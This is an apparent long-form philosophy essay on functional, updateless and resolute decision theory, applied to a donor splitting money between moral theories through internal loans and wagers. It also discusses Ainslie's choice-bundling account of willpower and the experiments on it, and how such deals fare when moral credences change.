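In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) accepts that people who leave the $1,000 behind usually end up richer than those who take both transparent boxes. He still thinks taking both is rational, because someone who can see $1,000,000 is guaranteed an extra $1,000 by doing so. People who would choose rationally usually end up poorer because the prediction determined whether the second box was full. On this view, it could be useful to be someone who pays Omega even if paying isn't rational. Similarly, the donor could wish before the study that she were the kind of person who honours bets, and still have no reason to honour this one.

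Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor punishes people only for taking both boxes, not for how they reason. They add that if it is rational to commit yourself to an act in advance, it is also rational to act predictably as though you had. But someone who accepts Schwarz's distinction will say that the commitment and the act have different consequences, because only the commitment can cause the predictor to fill the box.

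William MacAskill's 2019 critique of functional decision theory gives an example with higher stakes. You have to choose between two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you choose that box. The right box is empty, but choosing it costs $100. A predictor who makes one mistake in a trillion trillion put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would choose the right one, and she left a note saying so. Under functional decision theory, you should choose the left box, because someone who would do so even after reading such a note will almost never find a bomb there, and so nearly always saves $100.

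Supporters of the theory can reply that an agent who follows it will almost certainly never be in this position. The donor can't say the same about her wager, because each part of her had an even chance of losing it. But losing $4,000 is much less bad than burning to death, and the bet was reasonable when she made it. The bomb case is a strong objection to the claim that an agent should follow the best policy however much it harms her now, but it doesn't rule out a weaker reason to pay, one that serious harm can outweigh.

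MacAskill also argues that there is often no fact about whether two processes compute the same function. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It gives wrong answers if the sign means the same there as it does here, but it does the same arithmetic as ours if the sign means the opposite. The donor has a similar difficulty with last year's prediction. She reasoned about the loan then with less information and perhaps in a different mood, and it is unclear how similar that reasoning must be to her reasoning now for the two to count as the same computation. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no general method for working out what depends on a decision procedure's output, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

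*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating such choices as cooperation with your past self, which would be a consideration from outside decision theory. The donor could then be an ordinary causal decision theorist who also values loyalty to her earlier self. This seems the most natural explanation of why someone would honour a bet she actually made. It gives her less reason to honour one she never considered, because her earlier self was not relying on her. As a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* asks, "why stick with an agreement you never made?"

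### Where an updateless donor should start

The hitchhiker wants to live and to keep her money, and these goals are the same in the desert and in the city. The donor's situation is more complicated because the whole donor pays, and she cares about both causes. To find her best policy, she first needs a way to rank results that are better for one part of her and worse for the other.

If she ranked them by a fixed weighted sum, she might not need updateless choice. The wager, like the bet on the size of the universe, is consistent with a single set of weights, in which one unit of good for health counts as much as three for future generations. If she kept those weights whatever the result, all four decision theories would allow her to carry out the whole deal.

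The donor needs updateless choice when she would otherwise set the weights afresh after hearing the result. But the theory doesn't supply a set of weights for her to keep. In the case of the loan, she has at least three policies:

| | Health part's total | Future part's total |
|---|---|---|
| Make no loan | 15,000 | 8,000 |
| Lend and repay | 16,000 | 9,000 |
| Lend and default | 21,000 | 4,000 |

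The hitchhiker can't count on being rescued and then refusing to pay, because the driver would probably foresee her refusal, but the donor can lend and default because she controls both steps. If she gives the two parts' units equal weight, the two lending policies tie at 25,000. If she gives even slightly more weight to the health part's units, the best policy is to lend and default, and an updateless donor will follow it. She has a reason to repay only if her starting point also guarantees the future part at least the 8,000 units it would have had without a loan, which a bargain between the parts does and updateless decision theory doesn't.

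She also needs a starting date. Suppose she sets the terms of the wager by the Nash formula, with the 60/40 split as the no-deal outcome and the credences as exponents. The debts depend on how likely the method seemed at the start:

| Chance that the method works | Future part owes if it fails | Health part owes if it works |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $4,000 | $267 |
| 50% | $4,000 | $2,400 |
| 10% | $1,467 | $6,000 |
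| 1% | $133 | $6,000 |

An imaginary bet, unlike one she really made, has no set date or terms, so the amount her future part owes depends on the date she picks. Suppose she gave the method a 10% chance of working three years ago and a 50% chance just before the study. Her future part owes $1,467 if she dates the bet to three years ago, $4,000 if she dates it to just before the study, and nothing if she dates it to today.

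Meacham considers several ways to choose the starting credences. An agent could use the first credences she ever had, but he finds this arbitrary, since she might as well use her last ones. He prefers the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence, or those that an ideal person in her situation would start with. Under either option, her debts don't depend on what she happened to believe as a child. But people disagree about what it is reasonable to believe without evidence, so two donors with the same values and the same evidence today could owe different amounts.

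Some people think it is wrong for an agent to act on beliefs that she has since improved. Meacham replies that this complaint is hard to state without assuming that standard decision theory is correct. If cohesive decision theory is right, acting on the best initial strategy is the reasonable thing to do given her current credences. His reply shows that the complaint isn't decisive, but it gives no reason to accept his theory. That reason has to come from the theory's advice in particular cases, and people who find it absurd to pay Omega will count its advice to pay against it.

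The starting beliefs must also cover things that didn't happen. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise play Omega's game. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so you should pay only if p is below about 33%. When you meet Omega, you know you haven't met No-mega, but an updateless agent still has to use the probability she gave to meeting No-mega at the start. Someone with unusual starting beliefs could therefore refuse Omega and still be updateless.

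Another commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* considers an agent built for a world where the coin lands tails, whose starting beliefs and values don't cover heads at all. This agent has no reason to pay. A person who grew up knowing that the universe is small may be in the same position with Dai's bet. Whether that person owes anything then depends on whether they should start from beliefs they never held.

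The same question arises for values, because Meacham's formula uses the agent's initial utilities. He also describes a version that uses her current utilities and her best estimate of what her initial credences might have been. The two versions give the same result for a donor whose values have stayed the same, but their results can differ once her moral beliefs have changed.

### Parts that disagree about how to choose

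The donor might be unsure which decision theory is right. MacAskill's *Smokers, Psychos, and Decision-Theoretic Uncertainty* (2016) extends the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness from moral theories to decision theories. Decision theories are easier to compare than moral theories because they can all evaluate the same outcomes on the same scale.

He supports this approach with Newcomb's problem, the version of the box problem in which you can't see whether the second box is full. If the predictor is 99% reliable and the first box always holds $1,000, taking only the second box is better by $979,000 on the evidential theory and worse by $1,000 on the causal theory. A credence of about 0.1% in the evidential theory is then enough for you to take only the second box. But if the first box holds $900,000, you need a credence of about 92%. Many people do feel more inclined to take both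 boxes as the guaranteed amount grows, and uncertainty between the theories would explain why.

For the counterfactual mugging, paying costs $100 on the causal theory and is worth $4,950 on the updateless one. You should therefore pay if you have more than about 2% credence in updateless decision theory. The donor's deals offer smaller gains in proportion to what the losing part pays, so they need much more credence:

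| Payment | Loss on the causal theory | Gain on the updateless theory | Credence needed in the updateless theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | $100 | $4,950 | 2% |
| Wager, method fails | 4,000 | 2,500 | 62% |
| Loan | 5,000 | 1,000 | 83% |
| Wager, method works | 3,000 | 500 | 86% |

The donor's figures are in the paying part's own units and assume that the deal would not have happened if she were unwilling to pay. With 70% credence in the updateless theory, the future part should pay if it loses the bet, but the health part should not pay if it loses. If the donor can foresee this, the future part shouldn't accept the bet.

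*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill et al., 2021) extends the approach. It argues that an altruist who is unsure between causal and evidential decision theory should usually follow the evidential one if enough other agents make correlated decisions. Each of those agents raises the stakes under the evidential theory but not under the causal one. For the donor, 1,000 winners and 1,000 losers who reason as she does could outweigh a strong belief in causal decision theory. An opponent of fanaticism may find this suspicious, because a theory she thinks is probably false would control her choice merely by assigning it enormous stakes.

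Suppose the donor has 50% credence in each of causal and updateless decision theory, whatever her moral view. Under a bargaining approach, she could instead split both the health part's $6,000 and the future part's $4,000 equally between a causal half and an updateless half. The causal halves would like to bet, but without a trustee nobody can trust them to pay. The updateless halves can make the original bet at half the size, so the future part pays $2,000 if the method fails and the health part pays $1,500 if it works. This preserves half of the gains, or 250 expected units for the health part and 1,250 for the future part.

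The donor still has to decide whether to average the decision theories or divide her money between them, and she might be unsure about that too. A theory of how to respond to uncertainty about decision theories could be wrong, which seems to call for another theory, and so on forever. The economist Philip Trammell showed in 2021 that under certain conditions this regress does no harm, because the evaluations get closer together at each level.

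Suppose an agent is unsure whether paying Omega is worth −$100 or $4,950. She considers two rules for combining these values. One takes the midpoint, and the other is more cautious and goes a fifth of the way up from the lower number. The rules give $2,425 and $910. If she is unsure which rule to use, she can apply both to those results, which gives about $1,668 and $1,213. Each time she repeats this, the gap shrinks by 70%, and the values approach about $1,343, so she should pay.

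This works only if the rules at every level give numbers that she can compare. Some rules only pick a winner, such as the rule of following whichever decision theory she finds most plausible. If she has some credence in a rule like that, she has no number from it to combine with the other rules' numbers. She then has to stop at some level and act on a rule that she isn't sure is right.

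## Keeping a deal over many choices

An agent who makes an internal loan has to choose at least twice, once when one part lends and again when the other should repay. Suppose she has two parts, N and F, and each owns 50 units of her money a year. N buys bed nets, and a unit of money is always worth 1 to it. F pays for famine relief, and because there is a famine this year, a unit is worth 3 to it now but only 1 next year.

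Without a deal, F gets 50 × 3 + 50 × 1 = 200, and N gets 50 + 50 = 100. But N could lend F 40 this year in return for 50 next year. F would then spend 90 on the famine this year and nothing next year, for a total of 270. N would spend 10 this year and 100 next year, for a total of 110. Both parts prefer this to no deal.

By the second year, the famine is over and F has already benefited. If the agent ignores the loan and divides her money from scratch, each part gets another 50.

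| First year | Second year | F's total | N's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loan | 50 each | 200 | 100 |
| N lends 40 | F repays 50 | 270 | 110 |
| N lends 40 | 50 each | 320 | 60 |

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

The table lists the three outcomes of a small decision tree, in which the agent first chooses whether to lend and, if she does, later chooses whether to repay. What she chooses depends on how she treats her own later choice.

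A naive chooser follows whichever plan looks best at the moment, without asking whether she will carry it out. This year she likes the plan of lending and repaying, so she lends. Next year she reconsiders and splits the money equally. N ends up with 60, 40 less than if it had never lent.

A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the end of the tree. She predicts that she would split next year's money equally, so she rules out the plan of lending and repaying. N would do worse by lending without being repaid than by keeping its money, so there is no loan, and the parts get 200 and 100. If she is unsure what she will do, N should lend only if the chance of repayment is at least 80%. At exactly 80%, N expects 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 60 = 100, the same as without a loan.

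A resolute chooser plans to lend and repay, and next year she repays because she made that plan, even though she wouldn't if she decided again then. F gets 270 and N gets 110. Resolute choice resembles updateless choice, but it requires a plan that the agent actually made, so it doesn't cover Dai's imaginary bet. *Naive, resolute or sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito 2007) uses the same three labels in a study of dynamic decision making.

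As with the donor's wager, the agent wouldn't need to be resolute if she kept the same weights throughout. If she counted each unit of N's good as three units of F's in both years, she could make the loan and would repay it even if she decided afresh.

### Tying yourself to the mast

The social theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of someone who plans around his own later choices. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens sing, but he expects their song to lure him into danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), he tells his companions to tie him to the mast and to resist his attempts to free himself. The second instruction is essential. Similarly, if the agent gives next year's 50 to a trustee who will return it whenever she asks, N has no more security than before.

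Milder arrangements leave the choice open but make it harder to change course. The same encyclopedia entry describes someone who always means to save for retirement but spends the money when the time comes. She could join a workplace scheme that deducts savings from her pay, requires a month's notice to leave and charges a penalty for withdrawals. If she hates breaking promises, she could instead promise a friend that she will save.

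Such arrangements can be worth paying for. If a trustee charges F 5 units in the first year, F loses 15 units of good but still gets 255, compared with 200 without a loan. The loan would benefit F at any fee below about 23 units. In an organisation, a central funder can act as the trustee.

But a trustee may also enforce a deal that has gone wrong. Suppose there is a second famine next year, so money is again worth 3 per unit to F. After borrowing and repaying, F has 270 over the two years, when it would have had 300 without the loan. The parts could have agreed in advance to postpone repayment in a second famine, but only if they had thought of the possibility.

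### Reasons to stick to a plan

Edward McClennen and David Gauthier think a rational agent often doesn't need to bind itself in advance. In their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, being rational means following the way of deliberating that best serves your concerns, even if it doesn't always choose the act that best serves them. A sophisticated chooser judges each act by what it will achieve from then on, and so gets 200 for F and 100 for N. A resolute chooser gets more for both parts and doesn't have to pay a trustee.

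McClennen and Gauthier accept that this has surprising consequences. In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay you, or not, hours before you are due to drink, so by then you will have no reason to drink. If you can foresee that you won't drink, you probably can't form the intention. McClennen and Gauthier hold that if you do well to adopt the plan, rationality requires you to carry it out. Someone who reasons this way can form the intention and collect the money. Many philosophers count this against the theory, because they find it absurd to drink a toxin for nothing.

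In a 1994 essay, Gauthier limits the requirement to cases where you still expect to do better by completing the plan than you would have done if you had never adopted it. The person who drinks the toxin passes this test, since a day of illness with $1 million is better than neither. If we apply the test to each part separately, F passes when it repays after a single famine, because 270 is more than 200, but fails after a second famine, because 270 is less than 300.

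The part that loses a wager also fails Gauthier's test, because it would have been better off without the bet. So his argument supports repaying an ordinary loan but not paying a lost wager. Updateless decision theory can support paying in both cases.

Michael Bratman argues that we can't pursue complicated projects if we reopen every question whenever we act, so he thinks there is some rational pressure to keep to a plan unless there is a problem with it. This matters most when an agent can't compare two of her values. John Broome imagines Abraham deciding whether to obey God and sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose neither obeying nor refusing is better, and they aren't equally good either. Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain. At its foot he may just as reasonably turn back, but by then he has damaged his son's trust in him, so the result is worse than if he had stayed at home.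 He would have avoided this by keeping to either plan.

An agent whose parts have no common scale can make the same mistake. She might spend half her money training as a surgeon and the other half retraining as a climate scientist, when both parts would have preferred her to stay with one career and share the proceeds.

Bratman also thinks a planner should consider how she will see things at the end of the plan, and avoid changes she will regret. This works well for the retirement saver, who will be poor and regret it if she spends each contribution. It works less well for the loan, because an agent who defaults can regret what happened to N but also be glad of the extra 50 for famine relief. Unless she already gives N's claim priority, she can't decide what to do by anticipating regret.

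Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resoluteness is as important as these philosophers think. If you are surfing the web when you should be writing a memo, one more second will never stop you from finishing. You don't need to decide in advance when to stop, as long as you stop in time to finish. An internal debt could work the same way if N had no urgent use for the money. F could repay in the second, third or fourth year, and the agent would be at fault only if she kept putting it off until N could no longer get what the deal was meant to give it. This flexibility would have helped in the second famine, but a default is harder to notice without a deadline.

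### Whether rationality makes demands across time

Brian Hedden holds that what it is rational for you to do now depends on what you now believe and want, and that your past attitudes matter only as evidence, as another person's would. On this view, you can't be irrational merely because your choices at different times fit together badly.

One of Hedden's arguments uses a machine that destroys your body and builds an exact copy in each of two cities. Philosophers disagree about whether you would be both copies, one of them or neither. Hedden thinks we should be able to say what it is rational for the copies to believe or do without settling that question. But if rationality required people to stay consistent with their own earlier attitudes, we would have to know which earlier attitudes were theirs. Suppose the agent went through the machine between the two years of the loan. On Hedden's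 view, each copy should decide what to do about N from its own present values and evidence, and so should an agent who never used the machine.

He also has an explanation for why rational people sometimes do badly over time. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose what is best for them and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. We don't conclude that either was irrational, since neither could choose for both. Similarly, the agent never gets to choose the whole sequence of lending and repaying. This year she can lend or not, and next year she can repay or not. (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defended Eve in much the same way when she took one piece of apple after another.)

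Bratman could reply that people do choose sequences, since deciding on a plan is an act with its own effects. Hedden can grant the effects and still say that the decision doesn't bind anyone later unless they have a reason at that time to follow it. So the dispute is about whether a past decision can itself be a reason. The success of resolute agents doesn't settle this, because it might only show that people do better if they are disposed to treat plans as binding.

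Hedden's view still allows internal loans. If the agent still cares next year that N lent its money in good faith, she will have a reason at that time to repay. She can also use a trustee, or expect future loans to depend on her record. But if Hedden is right, the mere fact that she once planned to repay doesn't settle whether she should.

### Willpower as a bargain between successive interests

The psychiatrist George Ainslie, who explains willpower through alternating interests, has an account of how people keep plans without external constraints or a special respect for past decisions. It begins with how people value delayed rewards. Suppose the present value of a reward is A/(1 + D), where A is its size and D is the delay in days. A reward of 60 now is worth 60, but a reward of 100 tomorrow is worth only 50, so you take the 60.

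Ten days earlier, you would have preferred the 100, because the smaller reward would have been worth 60/11, or about 5.5, and the larger one 100/12, or about 8.3. Your preference changes half a day before the smaller reward is due, when your short-range interest in the 60 becomes stronger than your long-range interest in the 100.

This reversal happens because value falls hyperbolically with delay, steeply at first and then more slowly. Under the exponential discounting that economists usually assume, each extra day of delay reduces value by the same proportion, so the passage of time alone would never reverse the preference.

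Now suppose you will face the same choice every five days, and you compare always taking the smaller reward with always waiting for the larger one. These are the present values of the two series:

| Number of choices | Smaller reward every time | Larger reward every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| 3 | 75.5 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| 5 | 82.1 | 83.0 |

The smaller rewards are worth more in total with up to four choices, and the larger ones are worth more with five. Choosing the larger reward today loses you 10 however many choices follow. But in each later pair the larger reward is worth more to you now, because an extra day makes little difference when both rewards are far away. With five choices, those gains add up to more than 10. Under exponential discounting, either the smaller reward would be worth more in every pair or the larger one would, so adding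 more pairs would never change the result.

Ainslie calls this choice bundling, and he thinks it is what people usually mean by willpower. *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* (Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) describes someone deciding whether to go jogging on a cold, wet morning. If only the next hour matters, she should stay in bed. But she may take her choice as the best available sign of whether she is someone who jogs in any weather. Staying in bed today would then make it harder for her to believe that she will get up tomorrow.

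The bargain is between her interests at successive times, which are never present together. Each morning's short-range interest gives up a lie-in because it also has some stake in the benefits of later jogs. It expects those benefits only if the other interests cooperate, and a lapse would set a precedent for them. Ainslie (2012), in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, describes the result as a self-enforcing contract that arises from how a person predicts her own behaviour. The contract doesn't require a separate faculty of will that overrules her desires.

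Precedents leave room for exceptions. A jogger who takes her birthday off can expect to run the next day, since she won't have another birthday for a year. "I'm tired" is a much worse excuse because it will be available again tomorrow. People also find loopholes. The economist Thomas Schelling, who had struggled to give up smoking, described how a smoker might agree to pay fines if her friends or family caught her with a cigarette, and then find reasons to travel out of town alone.

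### Experiments on bundling

Ainslie's theory includes two claims that need separate tests. One is that people and animals will wait longer for rewards if a single choice determines a whole series of them. The other is that people can get a similar effect by treating separate choices as a series.

Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, tested the first claim on eight rats. One lever gave a rat 25 to 150 microlitres of sugar solution at once, depending on the session, and the other gave it 150 microlitres after three seconds. In half of the 72 sessions, each press produced one reward. In the other half, it produced the chosen reward three times, at six-second intervals. The rats chose the delayed reward significantly more often when it came in threes, both in the first half of the experiment (p < .001) and in the second (p = .03). The difference was clear when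 the immediate reward was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres. At the other sizes, the rats strongly preferred one lever anyway.

A later experiment gave separate groups of rats one, three or nine rewards per choice. Only the group with nine waited significantly more than the others. When those rats went back to single rewards, they were more patient than before, even though nothing then tied one choice to the next.

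Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested both claims on people in 2001. According to the systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, participants faced a series of choices between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, with some time between the choices. One group chose freely each time. A second group also chose freely, but the experimenters suggested at the start that the first choice would usually predict the rest. A third group had to make one choice for the whole series. The review reports that the suggestion made people more patient, and that having to choose for the whole series made them more patient still. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, add that the suggestion had a significant effect on choices about food, but that its effect on choices about money fell short of significance.

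In 2010, Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues used the same three conditions with cigarette smokers, and the suggestion did have a significant effect on choices about money. The review includes four bundling experiments, three of which had positive results.

However, the suggestion may have done more than encourage people to see their choices as a series. Kirby and Guastello told participants that their present choice was "the best indication of how you will choose every time". Schuhr, in *Regulation of Choice Behavior*, objects that this states as fact a claim that nobody had established and that is probably false. Participants might have become patient because they believed the experimenters, or because they guessed what the experimenters wanted.

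Stein and Madden dealt with a different problem. People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, and a bundle of three rewards is usually worth three times as much as a single one. They therefore kept the totals fixed. Online participants chose between $500 now and $1,000 later, or between the same totals in three or nine instalments. The delay before the first larger payment was also the interval between payments. The researchers adjusted it until they found the delay at which each person was indifferent:

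| Payments per choice | Average delay at indifference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 266 days |
| 3 | 443 days |
| 9 | 715 days |

The study had 252 participants. Thirty failed an attention check, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Adding up the discounted values, as in the jogger's sums, predicted the average results fairly well, though individuals varied so much that Stein and Madden couldn't show that the predictions were equivalent to what people did. The payments were also hypothetical. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, a study of 302 cigarette smokers, found that bundling had a larger effect on how much people cared about delayed losses than about delayed gains. That would be useful for smokers, because the delayed outcomes of smoking are mostly bad.

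Ainslie and colleagues used real money in their 2018 working paper. They think the two earlier human experiments with free, suggested and forced choices had methodological problems so serious that no one can claim to have observed bundling in them. They designed their own treatments to distinguish bundling from the effect of larger sums and from commitment in advance, and they report strong support for the theory. Ainslie is not a neutral judge of the theory, but this test is more careful than the earlier ones.

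The first claim therefore has good support. The evidence for the second is weaker, because a person who makes one binding choice for a whole series has no later temptation to resist. Some psychologists have proposed that seeing a choice as one of a series can weaken self-control. For example, someone may find it easier to eat an unhealthy breakfast today because she can choose a healthy one tomorrow.

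### Evidence about later choices, or a cause of them

That breakfast eater has noticed an option missing from the calculation for the five choices, which compares only taking the smaller reward every time with waiting every time. You could also take the 60 today and wait on the other four occasions. That plan has a present value of 93.0, compared with 83.0 for waiting every time, so you have a reason to wait today only if doing so makes you more likely to wait later.

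You lose 10 by waiting today. Over the next four choices, the larger rewards are together worth about 11 more than the smaller ones in today's values. So waiting today is worthwhile only if it raises your chance of waiting on each later occasion by at least 91 percentage points. That threshold falls to 61 points if the series has ten choices instead of five, and to 46 if it has twenty.

Bratman objects that today's choice may be only evidence about the later ones. Suppose conscientiousness determines both whether people jog today and whether they jog next month. Jogging today would then be a good sign that they will jog next month, but it wouldn't cause them to. Jogging today for the sake of that evidence would be like giving up smoking in the lesion case, which an evidential decision theorist might do but a causal one wouldn't.

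Ainslie answers that today's choice is both evidence about your later choices and a partial cause of them, because you will use that evidence when you make them. If you stay in bed today instead of jogging, you will remember it tomorrow and be less confident that you will keep jogging. You will then expect fewer jogs to follow tomorrow's, so you will be more likely to stay in bed again. Getting up today has the opposite effect. Because today's choice affects later ones by changing your beliefs, even a causal decision theorist can take this effect into account.

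This seems right, but how strongly it applies depends on what else you know about yourself. Someone in her first week of jogging has little evidence about whether she will keep it up, so one lapse could easily convince her that she never will. Someone who has jogged for twenty years learns almost nothing from one missed morning. By Ainslie's reasoning, she should find it easier to take a day off, and perhaps she does. If so, her reliability must have some other source, such as habit or enjoyment.

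Robert Nozick suggested a way of linking choices that doesn't depend on prediction. A person can let one act stand for a whole class of acts, and value it accordingly. A dieter who sees an extra helping as standing for overeating in general may refuse it, even though one helping makes no difference to his weight. This avoids Bratman's objection, but it works only for people who care what their acts symbolise.

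### From temptations to lasting values

Ainslie's model applies to the loan if the agent expects more famines. Suppose the same two-year loan may become available again, and N will never lend again if F defaults. Each loan that F repays is worth 70 more to F than no loan, while defaulting gains F 50 once. If there is always a 50% chance of another round, F can expect one more loan on average, so it should repay. The same is true for any chance above about 42%. This doesn't require hyperbolic discounting, because F has an ordinary interest in borrowing again.

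But if the parts know which loan will be the last, F has no such reason to repay it, so N won't make it. The loan before that then becomes the last one, and the same reasoning applies, all the way back to the first. Uncertainty about which loan will be last prevents this. If an agent expects to make a deal only once, such as a bet on the size of the universe, there are no later deals for a precedent to affect.

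A deeper difference between a temptation and a moral value is that the temptation passes. The jogger who stays in bed will wish by lunchtime that she had got up, and she would have agreed the evening before. She holds this view for most of the day, and bundling helps it prevail over a brief exception. F favored spending money on famine relief before the loan, and favors it just as strongly when the debt falls due and a year later. If F gives way, one lasting value is conceding to another, and nobody can justify the concession by saying that F will soon favor it.

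The experiments don't cover F's case, because a rat or student who waits gets more of the same thing, sugar or money, while F's repayment goes to bed nets. F benefits only through later loans, so bundling gives it a reason to repay only if it cares about those loans and believes they depend on this repayment. A part with one overwhelming concern this year, such as a chance to end a famine for good, may meet neither condition.

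A lapse is also harder to recognise when the excuse is moral. A smoker who lights a cigarette after promising to stop knows she has broken her promise. An agent who keeps N's 50 to feed starving people can say, perhaps truly, that this was an emergency and that N would have understood. If she is right, insisting on repayment would be too rigid. But emergencies will arise in most years, and if each one excuses F from repaying, N will stop lending.

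One solution is for the parts to agree on the exceptions before they make the loan. They might let F postpone repayment if the United Nations declares a famine, but not just because the agent has read something upsetting about hunger. Like the jogger's birthday, a famine declaration is rare enough, and hard enough to invent, that N can accept the exception and still expect to be repaid.

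## Deals when moral beliefs change

So far the donor has learned new facts, but her credences in the two moral theories have stayed at 60% and 40%. A good argument can change them too. By the time a debt to her future part falls due, she may no longer believe the theory behind it.

### The Russian and his wife

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks for her consent to revoke the document.

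Parfit thinks the Russian's wife might well regard herself as still committed to her promise. A smoker who makes you promise to refuse him cigarettes and later begs for them can't release you, because addiction impairs his judgement. The Russian's judgement isn't impaired, so his wife can deny that he has released her only if she thinks the young man she made the promise to has, in a sense, gone, which would make her promise like one made to somebody who has since died.

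This relies on Parfit's view that personal identity consists largely in connections of memory, intention and character, which can be stronger or weaker. The same view also weakens promises. Parfit finds it plausible that you can bind only your present self, so a promise may no longer bind someone who has changed enough since making it.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses this point to object to the example. The estates will belong to the older man, so if one self can't bind another, the young man has no right to sign them away. Beck adds that twenty years will have changed the wife too, so her promise may have lapsed. And if her husband's change of ideals counts as a death, she is his widow, and the document gives a widow no say.

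In an internal loan, the donor makes the promise to herself. If she had changed as much as the Russian, the self who made the promise and could cancel it would be gone, so nobody could release her, but she would no longer be bound by it either. A donor who has only changed her mind about a moral theory has changed much less. She has the same memories, friends and habits as last year, so on Parfit's view she has little excuse for not repaying the loan, and little prevents her from releasing herself from it. The Russian's plan survives because he has a legal document and a wife who keeps her word, so it doesn't depend on him alone.

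### Three rules for the weights

The donor could fix the parts' weights when the deal is made, let them change with her credences, or adopt one policy at the start that specifies what to do for each way her credences might change. A commenter suggested that last option in reply to Dai's puzzle about the size of the universe.

In the original loan, her future part lends the health part $4,000 in the outbreak year and is owed $5,000 the next year. The table shows how much would go to future generations in the second year if her credence in their theory had changed by then. The second rule has two versions because she could divide the new money according to her credences but still honour old debts.

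| New credence in the future theory | Weights fixed at the deal | Present credence, debt cancelled | Present credence, debt kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $9,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| 40% | $9,000 | $4,000 | $9,000 |
| 10% | $9,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| 0% | $9,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

Fixed weights are hard to accept in the last row, where the donor would give 90% of her money to a cause that she now thinks has no claim on her. A donor who has lost a bet about the facts still cares about both causes when she pays, so she can at least say that the policy of betting served both, but a donor who has rejected one of the theories can't. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, makes a similar objection to resolute choice. Once you had a plan covering your whole life, you could never act on a new preference, and he doesn't see why "the dead hand of the past" should bind you so tightly.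 Under fixed weights, someone who was 95% sure of a religion at eighteen would have to give it 95% of her influence for the rest of her life.

Cancelling the debt avoids this, but it also cancels debts when the donor's credences haven't moved at all, so her future part would have no reason to lend. (Lloyd's rule of following only the contracts that the parts would have made with present evidence and credences does better here. It keeps the debt if nothing has changed and cancels it if she has rejected the theory, since a part with no credence would have had nothing to lend.)

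Keeping the debt while updating the shares treats the future part like an ordinary creditor. If you borrow from a friend and later come to despise their politics, you still owe them the money. But a friend would lose money if you defaulted, whereas a theory wouldn't. The top row also shows what happens when the donor comes to believe less in the borrower instead. Her health part now owns only $2,000, so it can't repay the full $5,000. The lender is no worse off, because it has taken over most of the borrower's share. If there were three parts, that share might go to the third, leaving the lender worse off.

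A policy with branches lets the parts settle these questions in advance. Suppose the donor thinks, before making the loan, that there is a 20% chance she will reject the future theory within the year and an 80% chance her credence in it will rise to 50%. Her expected credence is then 40%, which should equal her current credence, because if she expected it to rise or fall on average, she ought to change it now.

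If the parts agree that rejection cancels the debt, the future part has an 80% chance of getting $5,000, which is worth the $4,000 it lent. The health part can't offer more, because $5,000 is all it owns if the debt comes due. With a 30% chance of rejection, the future part could lend at most about $3,000 without expecting a loss. If the debt still holds after rejection, both parts can gain from the full loan, but the donor may have to send $5,000 to a cause she no longer believes in.

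The policy therefore shows what she would have to give up for the right to refuse, but not whether she should make sacrifices for a theory she has rejected. This seems the best way to handle a deal she is about to make, because she can choose the clause while she still takes both theories seriously. It helps much less with deals she never made. She also can't write a branch for a theory she has never heard of, except perhaps a general one that gives any new theory a share in proportion to its credence.

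### When the borrower succeeds

A lender can also lose even when the borrower repays in full. Suppose a funder has 100 units a year and gives equal weight to global health and to preventing global catastrophes. Health lends 20 this year in return for 25 next year. The catastrophe side spends the loan on research and community building, solves some important problems, and repays the 25. But this success raises the funder's credence in the catastrophe side's worldview to 80%. Next year, health gets a share of 20 plus the repayment of 25. That total of 45 is less than the 50 it would have had if it had not lent and the funder had not changed her mind. After that, it gets only 20 a year.

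Under fixed weights, health would get 75 next year and 50 a year after that, but the funder would have to ignore what she had learned. A policy with branches could protect the lender for a limited time, for instance by promising health at least 50 a year for five years.

Whether health needs this protection depends on why the credence rose. Suppose the projects were as likely to fail as to succeed, and failure would have cut the funder's credence in the borrower's worldview to 20%. After a failure, health would own 80 next year and could collect the borrower's remaining 20, for a total of 100. Its average across success and failure is 72.5. Without the loan, health would have kept the 20 it would otherwise have lent and received an average share of 50, for a total of 70. Lending therefore still gains health 2.5 on average.

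The loan would be a bad deal if the borrower's spending tended to raise the funder's credence in the borrower's worldview whether or not that worldview was right. For example, building a community might surround her with people who argue for one side. Health would then be risking a loss of 30 units a year for a profit of 5 units on the loan.

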